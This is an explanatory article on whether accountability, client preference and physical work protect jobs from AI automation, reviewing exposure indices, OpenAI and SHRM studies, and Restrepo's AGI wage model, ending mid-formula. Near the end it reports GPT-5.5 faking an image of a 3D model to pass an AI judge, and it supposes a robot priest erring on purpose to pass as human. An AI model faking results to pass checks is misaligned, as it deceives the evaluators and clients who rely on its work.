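# Do accountability, personal contact and physical work limit how many jobs AI can automate?

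## What exposure studies count, and where human requirements enter

In research on AI and work, *exposure* is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or greatly speed up. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) note in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that the OECD, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Economic Forum all use exposure estimates to describe which workers AI may affect.

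An exposure figure covers only what a machine could do. A doctor may still have to sign a prescription the machine drafts, a client may want to talk to a person, and a plumber has to crawl under the sink. Researchers disagree about how much these requirements limit *displacement*, the loss of jobs to machines. Part of the disagreement comes from how exposure figures are calculated.

### From tasks to a share of employment

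Most exposure studies start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, abilities and working conditions of about 900 occupations. The department surveys workers at randomly sampled businesses, covering about 200 occupations a year. The *Task Statements* file now lists 18,838 tasks, each belonging to one occupation. One task listed for acute care nurses is setting up, operating or monitoring invasive equipment such as ventilators and catheters. The *Task Ratings* file adds scores for each task's importance, relevance and frequency. A task is *core* if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance score is at least 3.0. Otherwise it is *supplemental*.

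The best-known AI ratings of these tasks come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. The team, from OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to know where large language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could save time. Annotators pictured a worker of average skill with a laptop and a model, and judged whether the model could cut the time for a task by at least half at equal quality. Quality was equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Each task then went into one of four classes:

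- E0: the model does not halve the time, or the quality drops.
- E1: the chatbot alone halves the time, as with translating or editing a text.
- E2: the chatbot alone does not, but software built on top of it could, for example a tool that searches a company's own documents.
- E3: the saving depends on a system that can also read or create images.

The researchers merged E3 into E2 for the analysis. Their main measure scores E1 tasks as 1, E2 tasks as 0.5 and E0 tasks as 0. E2 tasks get half a point because the additional software would require extra investment. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, also rated the tasks, and its ratings matched those of the human annotators about two-thirds of the time.

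An occupation's score is a weighted average of its task scores. Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. Mouchel and colleagues, who rebuilt the index with newer models, weighted each task by its estimated share of working time. An invented job, a letting agent with five tasks, illustrates the calculation.

| Task | Share of time | Class | Score | Share × score |
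|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write listings and letters | 25% | E1 | 1 | 0.250 |
| Check scanned payslips and identity papers | 15% | E3 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Choose the tenant and sign the lease for the owner | 20% | E2 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| Show flats to visitors | 30% | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fit locks and test smoke alarms | 10% | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole job | 100% | | | 0.425 |

The letting agent scores 0.425. Under the 2023 weighting, with the locks and alarms as the only supplemental task, the score would be 4/9, or 0.44.

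A task counts toward this number if software could halve the time it takes, so the number doesn't measure how much of the job software could take over. If the listings and letters took half as long, the agent would save an eighth of the working week. If somebody also built all the missing software, and it halved the time spent on leases and document checks, the agent would save three tenths of the week in total.

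The last step is to count the workers in each occupation. All letting agents have the same score, so all of them are counted if the cut-off is a tenth of tasks, and none are if it is half. Eloundou and colleagues found that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on how much credit is given for software that has not yet been built. *GPTs are GPTs*, the version published in *Science* in 2024, reports that the share of jobs with more than half their tasks affected rises from 1.8% with a simple chatbot to just over 46% with added software.

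### What the rubric does with signatures, visits and locks

One of the letting agent's tasks requires someone to be accountable for a decision, one involves meeting people, and one requires physical work. The 2023 rubric treats these tasks differently.

Contact with people lowers a task's exposure score. The annotators' instructions put any task that requires a high degree of human interaction, such as an in-person demonstration, in E0. Physical tasks also go in E0 because a language model can't perform them; one of the worked examples in the instructions is an inspector who cleans and repairs equipment. Eloundou and colleagues list 34 occupations with no exposed tasks, and nearly all are manual, such as stonemasons, roof bolters and dishwashers.

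Accountability has no such effect. The instructions place an allergist's task of prescribing medication in E2, even while noting that a human must still make the final decision. This is reasonable for a measure of time saved, since a doctor who starts from a good draft finishes sooner. But it means a task can count as exposed even when the law requires a person to be in charge of it. The labels were also inconsistent here. The annotators and GPT-4 tended to have trouble with several kinds of task, including those where a rule or norm calls for human oversight, judgement or empathy. Some later indices, including the IMF's, score such features separately.

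The 2023 annotators rated tasks for a model that could take in 2,000 words and knew no facts from the past year unless the user supplied them. Current systems can browse the web and carry out multi-step work in office software, as Mouchel and colleagues point out. Yet employment analysis in 2026 still uses the 2023 scores. They are also part of a newer kind of measure, *observed exposure*, which counts a task only where records show people doing it with AI. The version from the AI company Anthropic, based on use of its model Claude, requires a 2023 score of at least 0.5 before any use counts. A task that was rated E0 in 2023 because it involved meeting people therefore stays at zero, however often people now use Claude for it.

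### Why a score is not a forecast

Software may be capable of drafting the letting agent's leases well but not be permitted to finish the job, because the law requires a person's signature or the owner wants one. Even if the agency is free to use the software, it may find it too expensive or too much trouble. If it does adopt the software, the effect on employment depends on how the agency uses the hours saved. It could let an agent go, or it could cut its fees, win more flats and hire more agents.

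Eloundou and colleagues define exposure without distinguishing between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, and they warn that technically feasible automation won't necessarily happen. Usage records also suggest a large gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. Of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match to Anthropic's data, only 7.6% show any recorded use of Claude. This figure overstates the gap by an unknown amount, because the data cover only one company's product and leave out tasks with little traffic.

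Employment is even harder to infer from an exposure score. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) notes that exposure measures leave out wages, adoption costs, regulation and the extra demand that lower prices can bring, and concludes that they should not be used to forecast job losses. Nor does a low score guarantee that a job will last. Typewriter mechanics did fiddly manual work that robots never took over, but they lost that work when offices stopped using typewriters.

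### Earlier lists of what machines cannot do

Long before language models, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set out the standard account of which work is hard to automate in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They divided tasks into routine and nonroutine, and into cognitive and manual. A routine task follows rules that a programmer can write down, so a computer can replace the person doing it. In nonroutine cognitive work, such as persuading a client or solving a new problem, computers mostly made people more productive. They predicted that computers would neither replace nor help workers much in nonroutine manual work.

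The distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks soon became outdated. In 2004 Levy and Murnane gave turning left against oncoming traffic as an example of a task too complicated to reduce to rules. Six years later Google announced that it had converted several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, drew the conclusion that machine learning, which finds patterns in data and needs no hand-written rules, could reach almost any task except at a few "engineering bottlenecks". They named three:

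- *Perception and manipulation*: finding and handling irregular objects in cluttered places.
- *Creative intelligence*: producing ideas that are both new and valuable.
- *Social intelligence*: negotiating, persuading and caring, which depend on reading other people's emotions and responding to them.

Frey and Osborne worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they judged that all of its tasks could be automated with enough data and the equipment available at the time, and a 0 otherwise. They then trained a statistical classifier to predict the labels from nine O*NET variables that represented the bottlenecks to automation, and used it to estimate a probability of computerisation for each of 702 occupations. When they trained it on half of the labels, it predicted the other half well, which showed that the labels were consistent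 with one another but not that they were correct.

Occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7 made up 47% of US employment. Frey and Osborne described these jobs as potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", and wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs automation would remove. The 47% figure was later treated as a forecast anyway. Even the Oxford Martin School (2019), home of the research programme that grew out of the paper, called the figure a "startling prediction".

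Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast looked up to two decades ahead, so it can't be fully tested until 2033, but its method and its ranking of occupations already look weak. A single label for a whole occupation hides how much its tasks differ. *The atomic structure of work* (Gao and Huang, 2026) reviews later research and notes that estimates of this type fall sharply once researchers let tasks vary within an occupation. The experts of 2013 also assumed that most creative, social and nonroutine cognitive work would stay out of reach, an assumption that generative AI has made outdated. In the ILO's comparison, Frey and Osborne's scores fall as wages rise (a correlation of −0.56), while those of Eloundou and colleagues rise with wages (+0.42).

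Gao and Huang find the same reversal in the content of work. Physical work with tools was the most automatable kind on Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores and is the least exposed now, while planning and design have moved the other way. This is partly because the scores measure different things. Frey and Osborne considered robots and driverless vehicles, whereas a language-model rubric doesn't count what a robot could do. The low exposure of physical work in current studies is therefore weak evidence about what robots could automate.

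Accountability is largely missing from these early lists. Frey and Osborne's nine variables are finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped work space, originality, fine arts, social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. None of them measures whether someone must hold a licence or answer for a mistake. Their sketch of the bottlenecks uses the surgeon as an example of difficult handwork and leaves out the surgeon's liability. The paper discusses regulation and public acceptance under its limitations, as things that might slow the pace of automation.

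### Three requirements and three views of them

A *human requirement* is a reason why work needs a person even if AI can do the thinking. There are three kinds.

An *accountability requirement* is a law, licence, liability rule or expectation under which a person must decide, sign or answer for the result. For example, software can propose the drug for the allergist's prescription, but a licensed prescriber has to authorise it.

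A service has an *interpersonal requirement* if it is worth less, or clients refuse it, when no person provides it. This requirement protects a counsellor whose clients want a person to listen to them. It differs from Frey and Osborne's social intelligence, which was a claim about what machines could not do, because clients might still want a person even if a machine could read emotions perfectly.

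A task has a *physical requirement* when it needs movement, handling or presence in the real world. Gao and Huang use the example of a plumber called to a burst pipe. A language model can already schedule the visit and issue the invoice, but no system in use can get under the sink and fit the new section of pipe. Unlike a signature or a client's preference, this requirement depends on what AI is capable of, but the capability needed is that of robots rather than language models. The plumber also has to calm an anxious customer, so one visit can involve several requirements.

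People disagree about how these human requirements affect employment. The most optimistic view is that most jobs have at least one such requirement, and that this is enough to protect them even where AI can do much of the work. Others think the protection is temporary, because legislatures can change the law, customers can change their habits and engineers can build better robots. A third view is that a person will stay in the process, but that this won't save the jobs. If one letting agent can check and sign the leases that ten used to prepare, requiring a signature protects only one of the ten jobs.

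## The view that human requirements protect most jobs

An exposure score averages over tasks, but a single human requirement can keep a person in a job even when AI can do nearly everything else. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, notes that some measures rank court reporters among the five most exposed occupations, yet in most jurisdictions a human must still certify each transcript. While that rule stands, courts there can't rely on software alone for transcripts, however good it is.

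Supporters of this view think most jobs include some requirement for a human. Ladner (2025) argues in *Reality Check* that before an employer can replace a worker, AI has to be able to do the work, and the employer then has to overcome every non-technical obstacle. Airliners already fly with very little input from their pilots, but nobody has made a serious effort to remove the pilots, because the law forbids it and many passengers would refuse to board.

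Two organisations have tried to count the jobs with this kind of protection, and both have an interest in the answer. Richmond's study comes from OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT and sells the models that employers would use to automate work. OpenAI would probably meet less opposition if people expected AI to change their jobs without eliminating them. Ladner is the senior labour economist at SHRM, an association of human resources (HR) professionals. SHRM has nearly 340,000 members and sells courses on introducing AI at work.

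### How OpenAI sorted the jobs

Richmond calls the need for a person "human necessity" and distinguishes three kinds, which correspond closely to the three human requirements:

- *Regulatory and accountability necessity*: a licensed person has to approve or decide something, or a person has to take responsibility for the result. Judges and lawyers are examples.
- *Relational necessity*: the value of the service depends on trust, care, persuasion, teaching or human connection, as it does with teachers.
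- *Physical necessity*: someone has to act in the real world, as plumbers do.

GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's own models, put each occupation into a single category. Where more than one kind of necessity applied, physical took priority, then regulatory, then relational. The invented letting agent, who signs leases, meets visitors and fits locks, would be labelled "physical", although work on locks and smoke alarms takes up only a tenth of the week. The labels therefore understate how many jobs involve accountability or personal contact.

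They also don't show that many jobs have more than one requirement, which supports the view. A hospital nurse's job counts as physical because someone has to examine and treat the patient at the bedside. Even if a robot could do that, the nurse would still be legally responsible for the patient's safety, and many patients would still want a person.

The definition is also strict in that customers' preference for a person doesn't count as a necessity by itself. Richmond judges that AI may already be able to do almost all the work of an online customer service representative. Many customers would still rather talk to a person, and if such preferences keep people employed, the framework underestimates how protected their jobs are.

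Even on the strict definition, most occupations have a human necessity. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU*, applied the labels to 2,609 European occupations and classed 49% as physical, 28% as regulatory and 9% as relational, leaving 14% with no label. These are shares of job titles, so an occupation with a few hundred workers counts as much as one with a million. The combined 86% is still the best support in either OpenAI study for the claim that most jobs need a person for something.

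To get from the labels to likely outcomes, Richmond put each occupation through three questions in a fixed order:

1. Can AI do a large part of the work? If not, the job goes into the group with "less immediate change", and the other two questions don't matter.
2. If it can, would lower costs bring in enough extra business to raise employment? If so, the job may grow with AI.
3. If not, does the work still need a person? Jobs with a strong human necessity "will reorganize", and jobs without one are at higher risk of automation.

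For the first question, a task counts in full if a language model could help with it directly or through added software. Such tasks take up 60% of the letting agent's week, which is above the 50% cut-off in the European version. The job scored only 0.425 on the main measure of Eloundou and colleagues, however. If cheaper letting services didn't attract many more flat owners, the job would reach the third question, where any of the three labels would put it in the reorganised group.

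The table shows US results, with examples from OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026). Realised exposure is Richmond's measure of how much of the exposed work people already use ChatGPT for. A task counts as half realised if it appears in work-related conversations half as often as its share of working time would predict.

| Group | Examples | Share of jobs | Exposed task time | Realised exposure |
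|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% |
| Will reorganise | Lawyers, accountants, teachers | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% |
| May grow with AI | Tutors, personal financial advisers | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% |
| Less immediate change | Electricians, plumbers, roofers | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% |

The European shares are similar, at 14%, 27%, 12% and 47%. Richmond says the groups show where pressure may appear first and are not forecasts of job losses.

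### How much of this comes from human necessity

Only 18% of US jobs are in the high-risk group, but human necessity accounts for less than a third of the other 82%. The largest group, with 46% of jobs, faces less immediate change because current AI can't do much of the work. On average, only 27.4% of the task time in these jobs is exposed to AI, and Richmond's method classifies them without considering whether they need a person. Another 12% are in the group that may grow, based on expected demand. In the European version, for example, travel agents have no necessity label, but Richmond expects lower prices to expand demand for their services.

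The necessity label matters only for the remaining 42% of jobs, which would all be at higher risk without it. With it, 18% of all jobs stay at higher risk and 24% move to the reorganised group. The label therefore cuts the higher-risk group by more than half, but it moves only about a quarter of all jobs.

Even the 24% may be too high, because the European version's reorganised group also includes some occupations with weak human necessity if their employment is estimated to fall by no more than half a per cent. Richmond also expects that employment in the reorganised jobs may decline, because each remaining worker will get more done.

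A supporter of the view could reply that the 46% should count as well. Plumbers and roofers have low exposure because their work is physical, and physical work is one of the human requirements. Together, the two groups make up 70% of jobs. This is a reasonable description of what language models can do to employment now, but the exposure scores come from the 2023 rubric, which does not cover robots. OpenAI expects that advances in robotics could eventually broaden automation in these occupations. Richmond describes the group cautiously, writing that its mix of exposure, necessity and demand "does not yet point clearly to one dominant near-term outcome".

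The labels are also hard to check. The main text of the US study describes GPT-5.4 categorising each occupation, while the appendix describes structured rules applied to job titles and descriptions. Richmond compared the model's estimates of consumer demand with published research, but did not do the same for the necessity labels. Each label also gives only the main reason a person is needed, so it doesn't show whether that person is needed for a twentieth of the work or for most of it.

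Richmond offers one test of the framework as a whole, comparing ChatGPT use across the groups. Use is about three times as high in the high-risk group as in the group with less immediate change, which Richmond takes as confirmation that the groups are meaningful. Most of that gap comes from exposure, because people can use ChatGPT more in jobs where it can do more. Realised exposure divided by exposed task time is 26% for the high-risk jobs, 22% for the reorganised ones, and 31% and 23% for the other two groups.

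So a strong human necessity seems to make little difference to how much of the available AI help people use. But usage figures can't show whether the need for a lawyer protects the lawyer's job, because a lawyer can use ChatGPT all day and still have to answer for the contract. The figures also cover only consumer accounts in the second half of 2025, and Richmond matched conversations to tasks without knowing what job each user had. Unemployment figures don't settle the matter either. Since early 2024, unemployment has risen most in the jobs that Richmond expected to change least.

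### What SHRM asked workers

SHRM's *Automation, Generative AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment* draws on a survey of 20,262 US workers in March and April 2025. The workers estimated what share of their tasks was already automated. SHRM then asked them to imagine a technology that could do their whole job without help, and to say whether "real-world barriers" would still prevent the job from being automated. They could answer yes, no or don't know. SHRM treated "don't know" as meaning no definite barrier, so its count of jobs with barriers is conservative in that respect.

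SHRM calls these obstacles *nontechnical barriers*. Workers who reported one could then choose any number of types from a list. In the second survey, of 14,245 workers in April 2026, SHRM listed four:

- *Legal or regulatory requirements*: a law or regulation prevents full automation of the job.
- *Client preferences*: the employer's clients or customers prefer a person in the role.
- *Cost-effectiveness*: human labour is cheaper.
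- *Organisational constraints*: company policies, business practices or managers' decisions stand in the way.

The 2025 list had the first three, and both surveys also allowed workers to name some other barrier.

SHRM tells workers to assume that the technology works, so its surveys can't count a job as protected just because current AI does it badly, as Richmond's method can. That assumption also rules out physical work as a protection, since a technology that could do the letting agent's whole job could fit the locks. The two studies therefore count somewhat different protections. Both include legal requirements, but Richmond includes client preference, the most common barrier in SHRM's surveys, only when the relationship is part of the service. Cost and company policy aren't human requirements in the sense used here. An employer who keeps a worker because software is more expensive will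 reconsider when its price falls.

Even 20,000 answers are too few to describe more than 800 occupations separately. SHRM therefore based its estimate for each occupation partly on answers from people in similar occupations, giving more weight to the closest matches. It then combined the estimates with official employment figures.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with at least half of tasks automated | 15.1% | 20% |
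| Jobs with at least one nontechnical barrier | 63.3% | 60.4% |
| Jobs at least half automated and with no barrier | 6% | 5.1% |
| Client preference, as a share of jobs with a barrier | 73.6% | 62.7% |

The 60.4% figure is SHRM's strongest evidence for the view that human requirements protect most jobs. If workers are right about their own jobs, about three in five jobs would have some protection even from a technology that could do everything, while the other two in five, about 62 million jobs, would have none.

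The 60.4% may include jobs where workers had only cost or company policy in mind, which are not human requirements. In 2025, client preference was a barrier in 73.6% of the jobs that had any barrier, or 47% of all jobs. Some other jobs had a legal barrier but no client preference, so the share of all jobs with at least one of these two human requirements was between 47% and 63%. In 2026, client preference was a barrier in only 38% of all jobs.

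### How 20% becomes 5.1%

SHRM considers a job at high risk of displacement if at least half of its tasks are already automated and it has no nontechnical barrier. According to Ladner, the threshold is half because the technical step from mostly to fully automated is probably small, and because an employer may drop the remaining tasks or divide them among other staff.

In 2026, about 31.1 million jobs, or 20%, had at least half of their work automated. Only 7.9 million, or 5.1%, also had no barrier, so the barriers kept about 15% of all jobs out of the high-risk group. The other 80% were outside it because less than half of their work was automated. According to SHRM, workers most often reported that between 10% and 15% of their tasks were automated. Most jobs also count as lower risk in OpenAI's framework because machines don't yet do most of the work.

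The 5.1% is lower than the two headline figures would suggest. If barriers were as common in highly automated jobs as in all jobs, the share at high risk would be

20% × (100% − 60.4%) = 20% × 39.6% = 7.9%

or about 12.3 million jobs. SHRM's estimate is lower because workers in highly automated jobs reported more barriers than other workers did. The published shares imply that about 75% of highly automated jobs had at least one barrier in 2026, compared with 57% of the rest.

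This pattern was absent in 2025, when the same calculation gives 15.1% × 36.7% = 5.5%, slightly below the 6% that SHRM found. About 60% of highly automated jobs had a barrier that year, compared with about 64% of other jobs. If 60% of highly automated jobs had still had a barrier in 2026, the high-risk share would have risen to about 8%. It fell only because many more workers in these jobs reported a barrier, which is also SHRM's explanation.

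The barriers themselves are unlikely to have multiplied so quickly. The newly automated jobs can't account for the change, because even if they all had barriers, the jobs already at high risk in 2025 would have kept the share at about 6%. Some of the difference may come from SHRM's decision in 2026 to give less weight to workers whose reports of automation or AI use were extreme for their type of occupation. The rest presumably comes from how people answered the question. The risk measure may still be of some use, since job advertisements have fallen further in the occupations that SHRM rates as riskier.

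### Who reports a barrier

In 2025, occupations ranked much as supporters of the view would expect. Barriers were most common among health care practitioners (70.6%), followed by education and library staff (69.9%) and community and social service workers (69.1%). Food preparation and serving came last, at 57.4%. SHRM explained that patients strongly want human carers, while restaurant customers are unlikely to care how automated the cooking is. The differences were small, however, and SHRM estimated that more than half of the jobs had a barrier in 829 of 831 occupations. Averaging across similar occupations tends to reduce differences, but the narrow range could also mean that most people believe their own work needs a person.

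By 2026 the ranking had changed, and computer and mathematical occupations came first at 78.2%, up from 62.3% the year before. Food preparation and serving was still last, now at 49.6%. The three most automated groups (computer and mathematical, engineering, and business and finance) now also had the most barriers.

SHRM suggests that people who work with AI every day better understand where a person is still needed. That may be true, but workers were asked to assume a technology that could do their entire job. If programmers reported a barrier because they know how often AI makes mistakes, they were describing a technical limit they had been asked to set aside. Their answers would then reflect how good AI was in April 2026, not what would protect their jobs once it improved.

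The 78.2% may have other explanations. Programmers had more reason than most people to worry about AI in 2026, and people who feel threatened may look harder for reasons they can't be replaced. Programmers may also have been thinking of company policy, which their employers can change. Legal requirements probably don't explain most of the 78.2%, because few programmers need a licence to work.

The automation figures depend on workers' judgement too. The share of computer jobs with at least half of their tasks automated rose from 32% to 51.2% in a year. SHRM thinks much of this increase is real, but that workers have probably also become more aware of automation. It defines an automated task as one completed without human intervention, but workers who use AI assistants probably didn't all apply that definition strictly.

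Legal barriers should be the easiest to confirm, because anyone can look up the rule. In 2025, workers reported legal barriers to full automation in 26% of all US jobs, or 41.5% of the jobs with a barrier. They reported cost as a barrier in 23% of all jobs.

SHRM's figures for its own profession suggest that some workers interpret "legal" too broadly. *Automation, Generative AI, and Job Displacement Risk in HR Employment* reports that 51.2% of HR jobs with a barrier had a legal one, which is a third of all HR jobs. SHRM says this is because HR work is often closely tied to law and regulation. But a law about how companies may hire and dismiss people doesn't necessarily require a human to do the HR work. The same analysis put 9.3% of HR jobs at high risk, compared with 6% of all jobs, so SHRM didn't make its members' jobs look safer than average.

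SHRM's case depends most on client preference, which is also the barrier that has weakened. Its share of the jobs with a barrier fell from 73.6% to 62.7% in one year. The new option for organisational constraints may have attracted some workers who would otherwise have chosen client preference, although they could choose both. SHRM can't identify the cause from its data, but thinks that clients may be getting used to AI and that workers may have less faith in personal contact as a protection. It thinks legal barriers may last longer because changing state and federal law is slow and often politically impossible. Ladner had already warned in 2025 that more jobs would be at risk as customers became comfortable with AI.

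## The view that these protections are temporary

Ladner's warning about customers can also apply to every other protection. A plumber's job is safe because robots are clumsy, or because a capable robot would cost too much. A court reporter's job depends on a rule that legislators could repeal, and a counsellor's depends on clients who currently want a person. People who think the protections are temporary can accept that most jobs need a person in 2026 but doubt that they still will in 2046.

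OpenAI partly agrees. Richmond writes that the need for personal contact largely reflects what people prefer today and could change. The need for physical work could also change as robotics advances. Richmond says even the jobs expected to change least aren't "permanently insulated".

The economists Korinek and Juelfs (2022) argue in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* that no physical or economic law prevents machines from surpassing human intelligence and dexterity. Machines would only need to be able to do every task that people pay for, including tasks that take emotional intelligence. They wouldn't need consciousness or a soul. History gives some reason for optimism, since 63.5% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that didn't exist in 1940. But Korinek and Juelfs point out that in the past, displaced workers could always move to work that only people could do, and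 there may be no such work left.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages in that case. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. The model describes an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means knowing how to do every kind of useful work with computers, given enough computing power. For any kind of work,

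amount done = human labour + (computing power used ÷ α)

where α is the computing power it takes to replace one unit of human labour. If computers can't do the work at all, α is infinite. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for all work, and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

Under these assumptions, physical and interpersonal requirements only add to the computing power needed to automate a job. Computers do physical work by controlling machines, and the model can count the machines' energy use as part of computing power. For personal contact, Restrepo supposes that enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch. He imagines a system that matches the best therapists in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and doubts that many patients would still insist on a human. He also doubts that parents would refuse better medical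 care for a sick child because a machine provided it.

Restrepo doesn't discuss accountability requirements in the same way. A law that only a person may sign makes α infinite for signing, however good the software is. The model requires α to be finite, so it in effect assumes that such laws will disappear.

The main distinction in the model is between two kinds of work:

- *Bottleneck work* is essential for growth. The economy can't grow without limit unless the amount of this work, or the value of an additional unit of it, also grows without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science.
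- *Supplementary work* is not. The economy can keep growing while the amount of this work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges.

Restrepo proves that computers eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. If only people produced energy and computers did everything else, the computers' output would keep growing while the energy supply stayed the same. Eventually an additional unit of energy would be valuable enough to justify moving some computing power into producing it.

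Once computers can do a job, the cost of the computing power sets a ceiling on the wage. Suppose it takes 1,000 units of computing power to replace an hour of an engineer's work, and each unit could produce 3 cents' worth of output elsewhere. The engineer's hour then saves $30 of computing power, so no employer would pay more than that for it. In the model, the value of a unit of computing power settles at a constant level, so the ceiling stays at $30 however large the economy becomes, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

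People can keep some supplementary work, but only because computing power has better uses. A hotel receptionist might keep the job because the available computing power is being used for work on fusion energy. The receptionist would be paid less than automation costs, since otherwise the hotel would automate the job. Judges are on Restrepo's list because growth doesn't depend on ever more judging, not because the law or the public insists on a human judge. The model therefore allows many jobs to survive, but it doesn't support the idea that they survive because they require a human.

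Restrepo also finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This argument fails if they would have to compete with the AI economy for land or energy. In *Discussion*, their published comment on the model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add that Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, so workers could still lose in the move from today's partial automation to full automation.

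Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages may rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks for people to move to, but that they collapse if human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it.

### Jobs that might stay human by preference or principle

Korinek and Juelfs give more weight than Restrepo does to the preference for human workers. They use *nostalgic jobs* to mean jobs, such as priest, judge and lawmaker, in which employers hire people only because they are human, even though machines would be cheaper and better. They think such jobs could keep many people employed at a living wage, but only under three conditions.

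A preference for human workers can protect jobs only if people can tell humans from machines. A robot priest with a better understanding of the human mind might pass for a human one, perhaps by making a few deliberate mistakes. A disclosure law could address this, if governments enforced it.

For these protections to last, people must also still prefer a human when the machine has an equal or better record. Korinek and Juelfs expect that preference to become hard to defend, because artificial judges could be more accurate and less biased, and driverless cars could kill far fewer people. Their argument is more convincing for drivers than for judges and lawmakers. A passenger mostly wants to arrive safely, but a citizen may think that only another citizen has the right to make laws or sentence people, and a better record wouldn't answer that objection.

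Finally, people need enough income, from work or capital, to pay for services performed by humans. If too few nostalgic jobs remain, competition among workers for them could push wages below the cost of living.

### How fast the technical barrier has moved

Remote work shows how quickly AI can overcome a technical limit. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The team, mostly from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought most of the projects from freelancers who had already completed them. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

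An agent receives the brief and the files and must deliver the finished product. Three human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5% and had completed work worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that model raising the best rate to 41.3% in November 2026, more than 16 times what it was 13 months earlier.

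Some of the early rise came from giving the agents better resources. In 2025 an attempt cost $2.34 on average. By July 2026 agents had up to 24 hours per project, a budget of $50 (or $150 for Fable 5), more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their work. This hardly matters for the question of jobs, because an employer can buy the same resources.

A bigger limitation is the choice of projects. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that needs physical labour, contact with clients or a team. They also left out most legal work because of concerns about personal data. The index therefore covers work with few or no human requirements. It could include preparing the letting agent's listings, but not showing flats, fitting locks or signing the lease for the owner. Even a score of 100% wouldn't show that the agent's job was at risk. The rise does show that AI's inability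 to do a project was a poor guide to whether it could do it the following year.

Finishing a well-described project is also easier than holding a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

### What could outlast the technical limits

Legislators may keep a rule long after its technical justification is gone, because a profession lobbies for it or voters want a person to blame. SHRM also expects legal barriers to outlast client preference.

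*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, in direct reply to Restrepo, that humans "will indeed be missed". On this account, growth is limited by the cost of having people check what machines produce, rather than the cost of automation. People would move into setting goals, verifying results and underwriting liability (agreeing to bear the loss if the work is wrong).

Some evidence suggests that checking is still hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge for the Remote Labor Index accepted 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a badly made 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the model. But this too is a weakness of current AI and may not last. Liability is the stronger part of the argument, because better software doesn't by itself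 settle who pays for a mistake.

People may prefer some work to be done by a human simply because it is a human doing it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement are part of what spectators pay for. They also note that people spend a larger share of their income on health care, entertainment and education as they get richer, while Restrepo's model keeps the mix of spending fixed. If people spend much of their new wealth on services they want from other people, labour's share of income needn't fall to zero. Thompson and colleagues accept, however, that the economy could keep growing without automating such work.

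*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that if computing power grows without limit, human physical labour will last only if at least one essential physical task cannot be automated with any finite amount of it. It is hard to believe that plumbing is such a task, because a human brain and body manage it with quite modest resources. If computing power levels off instead, a large but finite computing requirement can be enough to keep people in work.

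### Why the argument gives no date

Restrepo describes where the economy ends up but doesn't estimate when it will get there. His figures suggest it could be a long way off. He puts the capacity of the world's computers at 10²¹ operations per second, based on a 2023 estimate, and that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, the world's computers in 2023 had the capacity of 1,000 to 100,000 brains, compared with a population of eight billion people.

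Korinek and Juelfs do offer a formula for the time it takes until machines cost less than a worker's subsistence. If the cost of machines halves every two years,

years = 2 × log₂(cost of the machine ÷ cost of subsistence)

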